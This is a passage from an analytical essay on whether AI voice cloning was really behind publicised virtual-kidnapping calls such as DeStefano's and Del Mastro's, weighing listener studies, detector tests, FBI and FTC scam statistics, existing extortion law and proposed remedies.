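### How well people recognise a cloned voice

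Experiments give some support to DeStefano's belief. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran two tests using cloned voices of 220 American speakers. They made each clone with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, from only two recorded responses.

In one study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips in which the speakers said different things, and judged whether both clips came from the same person. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" every time when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

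In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found accuracy of 70% to 80% with less advanced clones.

The matching test is the more relevant one. Listeners usually accepted a clone as the person it copied and usually rejected a stranger who sounded similar. On this evidence, DeStefano was more likely to mistake a clone for her daughter than to mistake an actor or a stock recording for her. But the listeners were calm, heard clean clips and could compare the two voices directly. DeStefano was comparing sobs on a phone line with her memory, while she thought her daughter was hurt. She knew her daughter's voice far better than any listener in the study knew the voices they heard, which should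 have helped her, but fear and poor sound would have made the voice harder to recognize.

Lavan and colleagues had 50 listeners rate and classify 40 human voices and 40 clones, each clone made from about four minutes of speech. They found that clones can sound as real as human voices. But before the test they removed breaths and other noises from all the clips, and these are much of what a listener hears when someone sobs. Neither study tested crying or screaming, and the speakers in both were strangers to the listeners, so the studies can't show how reliably a frightened parent can tell her own child's sobs from another girl's.

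### What a parent's certainty is worth

A worked example shows how much the certainty of a parent could add. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10% of virtual kidnapping calls use a clone, and that a parent is certain of the voice in 80% of the calls with a clone and 20% of the others. Out of 100 calls, 10 use a clone and 8 of those parents are certain. The other 90 calls produce 18 certain parents. So 8 of the 26 certain parents heard a clone:

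$$P(\text{clone} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 0.31$$

Certainty triples the probability, but a clone is still less likely than not.

The result depends heavily on how often parents are certain when there is no clone. If they were certain in 70% of those calls, as the 2018 cases might suggest, the probability of a clone would be only about 11%, barely above the starting figure of 10%. Using the matching figures from Barrington and colleagues, 83% and 11%, gives about 45%. That is probably too high, because their listeners were not afraid. The starting figure is also a guess, and a different one would change every result.

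Publicity can further weaken a parent's certainty as evidence. Suppose that only convinced parents tell their stories to reporters, and that 10% of the calls in the news used a clone. Every parent in the news is then certain, whether or not her call used a clone, so her certainty leaves the probability at 10%. This selection also limits what the stories show about scams in general. Even if no scammer had ever used a clone, 100 calls would still produce 20 certain parents under the original assumptions, and some of them would end up on television.

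Real publicity is less selective than this. Some parents who go public, such as Johnson, admit to doubts. But reporters had an obvious reason to prefer a mother who "never doubted for one second", in DeStefano's words to Campbell. Her certainty is part of why the public knows about the call, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if the call had been chosen at random.

### What confirmation takes

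The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire in January 2024 is an example of a confirmed case. Barrington and colleagues report that an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received the 40-second message. The attribution to AI rests on much more than the message's content, though that alone would have made its authenticity easy to doubt. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, is known to have been behind the call, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, to have made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, $1 million.

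None of this depended on how the voice sounded to the people who answered. That call had gone through an identifiable company to thousands of phones, so it could be traced and there was plenty of audio to examine, whereas DeStefano's caller rang one phone from an unknown number.

A recording of DeStefano's call would have helped, but software might not have settled whether the voice was cloned. In 2024 an NPR team gave three detection companies 84 clips. About half were real speech by three reporters, and the rest were clones of their voices. The clips lasted five to eight seconds, about as long as the girl's lines in the call. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* reports that Pindrop's tool got all but three right, while AI or Not's got about half wrong. The third, AI Voice Detector, misclassified 20. After the company changed its thresholds, the tool made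 five errors but returned 32 clips as inconclusive.

Background noise and poor sound make AI-voice detectors less accurate, and DeStefano's call had a man shouting over a girl's sobs on a phone line. Detectors also have to be trained on the traces that each new generator leaves, so a negative result could simply have meant that the detector hadn't been trained on the software used. A positive result from a good detector would have been real evidence of a clone. Finding the same sobs in a stock recording or in a call to another victim would have been more decisive, and would have pointed away from a clone of her daughter's voice.

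## What an unverified case can support in an argument for law

An argument that starts from DeStefano's call and ends with a new law on AI needs five premises:

1. The call did harm.
2. AI caused the harm.
3. Such calls are common or growing.
4. Existing law does not reach them.
5. The proposed measure would help.

The evidence of harm is good. The 911 audio recorded DeStefano's fear as it happened, and a legislature can reasonably count death threats as harm even though she lost no money. The premise about AI is unproven, and a person crying into the phone is still the more likely explanation. The other three premises concern more than this one call, so lawmakers could have tested them without knowing how the callers produced the voice.

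### How common such calls are

In April 2023 the FBI's Siobhan Johnson told Karimi that the bureau had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since AI tools spread. That was only three months after DeStefano's call, when cheap and convincing clones were still new. Her statement also covered only the number of calls, and scammers could have switched from stock screams to clones without making more of them.

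Three years later, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gave a federal count of AI-related fraud, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about 1 million complaints in 2025, the FBI labelled 22,364 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. A complaint gets this label if it mentions AI, whether or not anyone has shown that the criminals used it, so a complaint like DeStefano's would have counted.

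| AI-related complaints, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19 million |

The FBI classes "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, as confidence and romance scams. It says victims "claimed" to have lost more than $5 million to distress scams. It has no separate category for fake kidnappings. They probably fall under extortion, but so does sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025.

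Some victims don't realize that a scam used AI, as the FBI notes of investment scams, while others will blame AI for a voice performed by a human actor. In calls like DeStefano's, wrongly blaming AI may be the more common error, because the victim soon learns that the voice was not her child's, and voice cloning is now a widely known explanation.

The figures also cannot show growth yet. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not published AI losses before, so the annual report has no earlier year for comparison. NBC Palm Springs' *FBI Warns of Surging AI Voice Cloning Scams* (2026) may still be right about a surge.

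The FTC's figures are larger and even less specific. The FTC (2026) received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than in 2024. Reports of government impostors rose 40%, partly because of fake messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a cloned voice. In June, the FTC (2026) announced separate losses for business impostors (nearly $1 billion) and government impostors (about $920 million), but none for people posing as relatives and none for AI.

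Surveys include fraud that nobody reports to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scams cost US adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses in FTC complaints. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that 12% of the scams in that survey involved AI or a deepfake. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) cites another survey, which estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call using a cloned voice within a year. But respondents usually can't know how a caller produced a voice, so these figures have the same weakness as the FBI's.

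Distress calls would make up a large part of AI fraud by value only if they were extremely underreported. In *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, Winters (2026) put the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported losses. Multiplying the $5 million for distress scams by 25 gives $125 million, about a fifth of the unadjusted losses that investors reported in AI-related cases. Financial loss is, however, a poor measure of the harm done by a call in which someone threatens to kill a child.

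There is better evidence that virtual kidnappers have started faking pictures. In *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams*, Schneier (2025) quotes an FBI warning about callers who send a photo or video of the supposed hostage. Comparing the images with real photos often reveals errors such as missing tattoos or wrong body proportions. A family can keep such a picture and check it, which DeStefano could not do with the sobbing she heard. However, the warning gives no count of these cases, and the passage Schneier quotes does not mention AI.

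### The Del Mastro case

The most prominent recent case has the same gap as DeStefano's. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro (2026) told the Senate Aging Committee about a call on 14 May 2026. A man said he had her daughter and asked, "does she have panic attacks?" Then a crying voice apologized. The man claimed that the 37-year-old daughter had witnessed a drug deal and that a cartel boss wanted $20,000.

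Del Mastro and her husband stayed on the phone for five and a half hours, driving between shops and sending $5,400 to Mexico in four payments. About four hours in, she heard the voice again, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you." The man later said he had released her daughter at a supermarket entrance, but nobody was there. Del Mastro called her daughter, who was at work.

In her written testimony, Del Mastro insists that the voice was her daughter's but never mentions AI. The claim that AI produced the voice comes from other accounts. Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, reported it as fact, although the police said only that they were investigating and the expert in the piece described voice cloning in general. The Senate Special Committee on Aging then listed Del Mastro as the victim of an AI-enabled scam. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping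 Scam Leads to Financial Loss*, an entry the organisation marks as AI-generated, calls the incident "a clear case". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* instead uses "reportedly" throughout. In October 2026, Arshad still reported only that the police were investigating.

A clone is more plausible in Del Mastro's case than in DeStefano's, because the software was far better by 2026. But the voice again said very little, all of it generic, and the man's question about panic attacks would have prepared Del Mastro for a voice that didn't sound quite normal. Nobody has publicly verified that the voice was cloned, so her case can't confirm DeStefano's.

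### What existing law covers

According to DeStefano, the Scottsdale police took the case no further because the caller had kidnapped nobody and received no money. The laws that best fit the call do not require a kidnapping or a payment.

The main federal law is 18 U.S.C. 875. Under subsection (b), anyone who makes an interstate or international threat to kidnap or injure someone, with intent to extort money, faces up to 20 years in prison. The threats DeStefano reported, against her daughter and herself, fit this provision, which does not require a real hostage, a payment or any particular technology. Subsection (a), on ransom demands, fits less well because it refers to the release of a "kidnapped person", and a defence lawyer could argue that there wasn't one.

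The caller's location is the uncertain element. Johnson told Karimi that most virtual kidnapping calls come from Mexico. A call from there would satisfy the federal law, but nobody has publicly traced this one.

Arizona's theft by extortion statute, section 13-1804, applies to someone who knowingly obtains, or seeks to obtain, property by threatening future injury. It doesn't require the call to have crossed a border. Seeking the money is enough, so prosecutors would not need the general attempt statute, section 13-1001, which covers a person who intentionally takes any step in a course of conduct planned to end in a crime.

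Family emergency scams such as the one aimed at Schildhorn contain no threat, but federal wire fraud law covers schemes to get money by deception over interstate lines, even if the scheme fails. Prosecutors have also used that law in virtual kidnapping cases, including in 2017, when they charged a Houston woman with wire fraud and money laundering.

When DeStefano told the Senate that this form of terror was unpunishable, she was describing a failure of enforcement. No account of the case mentions anyone asking the phone company where the call came from, which would have been an obvious first step. Even a willing detective might not have found the caller, who was possibly abroad, and there was no payment to trace. Del Mastro had receipts, a recipient's name and two phone numbers, but five months later the press had reported no arrest.

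Ferraro, a lawyer who advises on AI, told the Aging Committee that existing law already covers AI fraud, much as Givens had told the Judiciary subcommittee. The one gap he mentioned was that the FTC had proposed, but not yet adopted, an extension of its impersonation ban to cover impersonation of individuals. Closing that gap would let the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties from someone who poses as a relative, but it would not help anyone find that person.

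### What each remedy would have done

The value of most proposed remedies depends on whether the voice was a clone:

| Remedy | If it was a clone | If it was an actor or stock recording |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness rights | The daughter could sue whoever copied her voice, if she could find them | No digital copy, so no claim |
| Heavier penalties for using AI | A longer sentence, if police caught the caller and could prove he used AI | No effect |
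| Consent checks by cloning services | Might have stopped a caller who relied on a commercial service | No effect |
| Call detection | Might have warned DeStefano during the call | No warning, and perhaps false reassurance |
| Family password | Could have exposed the caller, if she had thought to ask | The same |

Likeness rights and heavier penalties can be enforced only after someone identifies the caller, and in this case no one did. A penalty for using AI would also require prosecutors to prove that the caller used it, and there is no recording to prove it from. The federal maximum for the threats is already 20 years, so weak penalties were not what protected the caller.

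Consent checks would act earlier. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, tested six cloning services and published the results in March 2025. It found that many lacked basic precautions, such as having the user read out a statement of consent or collecting identifying information. Arshad reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let researchers easily clone a voice from public audio and asked the user only to tick a box confirming the legal right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

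A spoken statement can work well if the service compares it with the sample. A scammer with a clip of the girl at a ski race could not make her read the statement. He could still use software on his own computer that has no such check, but many scammers want something cheap and easy, so an imperfect check can still prevent some calls. A test from 2025 can't establish what the services required in January 2023. Senator Maggie Hassan has asked cloning companies whether they now do more than take the user's word, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026).

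Detecting cloned voices on calls carries a risk that supporters rarely discuss. If the girl on the line was a live actor, an accurate detector would have classified the voice as human, and DeStefano, who was terrified, could have taken that as proof that her daughter was there. Even a correct warning might not have convinced her, since she dismissed one from another mother.

A family password works equally well against a clone, an actor and a recording, because it tests what the speaker knows and not how she sounds. Johnson recommended one to Karimi's readers in 2023, and Ferraro was still recommending one in 2026. But a frightened parent has to remember to use it. In DeStefano's case the man also refused to let her talk to the girl, though his refusal would have been a warning. A phone call to her real daughter ended the man's call. Neither a password nor a call to the relative requires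 a statute, although governments can pay to publicise both.

The chairman of the July 2026 hearing where Del Mastro appeared put forward measures that would also apply to scams using any kind of voice. In *Chairman's Opening Remarks*, Scott (2026) listed the Aging with AI Act and bills for a single federal portal for reporting scams, police training on elder fraud, and a national strategy led by the FBI. None of them regulates cloning tools. The portal comes closest to addressing DeStefano's complaint, since it would automatically pass reports to the relevant agencies, but someone would still have to investigate them.

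### The dispute over anecdotes

Critics of lawmaking by anecdote often cite the identifiable victim effect, the idea that people respond more to one named person than to statistics about many. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let participants donate part of a $5 payment to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so adding statistics to the girl's story seemed to reduce donations.

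The identifiable victim effect is less secure than its fame suggests. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with about 1,000 people. Research on persuasion is also mixed. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on health messages and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change intentions. This research concerns donors and patients rather than legislators, so it is weak evidence about how DeStefano's testimony affected the Senate.

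The risk of misdirection is easier to see in how senators used her case, for instance to call for a data privacy law. But the problem she described first-hand, that nobody would investigate, does not depend on whether the voice was cloned.

Claiming that something was made with AI can also do direct damage. In March 2021 the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of using AI to fabricate images of girls on her daughter's cheerleading team. He warned that anyone with a smartphone could do the same. Gizmodo reports that the main exhibit was a video of a girl vaping, which a police officer with no training in deepfakes had judged fake with his "naked eye". Experts who examined the video found no sign of fakery, and a teammate later swore that she had watched someone film it.

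Prosecutors admitted in May 2021 that they could not confirm the video was false, and dropped the charges that relied on the deepfake claim. By then the "deepfake cheer mom" was international news. Spone was still convicted in 2022 of three counts of misdemeanour harassment for sending anonymous messages to the girls, and received three years' probation. She appealed, and in 2023 sued the district attorney and others for defamation.

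Unlike Spone's case, DeStefano's has no named suspect whom a false attribution could injure, but the two are legally similar. The harassment charges against Spone survived without the AI claim because they concerned what she sent, not how it was made. An extortion charge against DeStefano's caller would survive for the same reason.

Lawmakers still have good reason to consider anecdotes, because statistics on a new crime exist only once an agency has decided to count it. The FBI published no figures for AI losses until its report for 2025, five years after Schildhorn had described a suspected clone. Loss figures may also miss people who hang up without paying, however frightening the call was. A legislature would have waited a long time for good numbers, and DeStefano's testimony was a sound reason to start collecting them and to ask the police what they do with such reports.

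Lawmakers also don't need DeStefano's call to justify precautions against cloning. Tests by Barrington and colleagues and by Consumer Reports show that clones can convince listeners and that people can make them without the speaker's consent. Other cases of fraud are also better supported. In one that Arshad describes, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Arshad cites Hong Kong police for the loss.

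The more a precaution burdens people, the more evidence it needs. Reading a sentence aloud takes most customers a few seconds, so a demonstrated risk of misuse is probably enough to justify asking for it, provided there is another route for people who have lost their speech and want to rebuild their voice from old recordings. A broad restriction on synthetic voices, of the kind Givens warned against, would need much stronger evidence than an unrecorded call.
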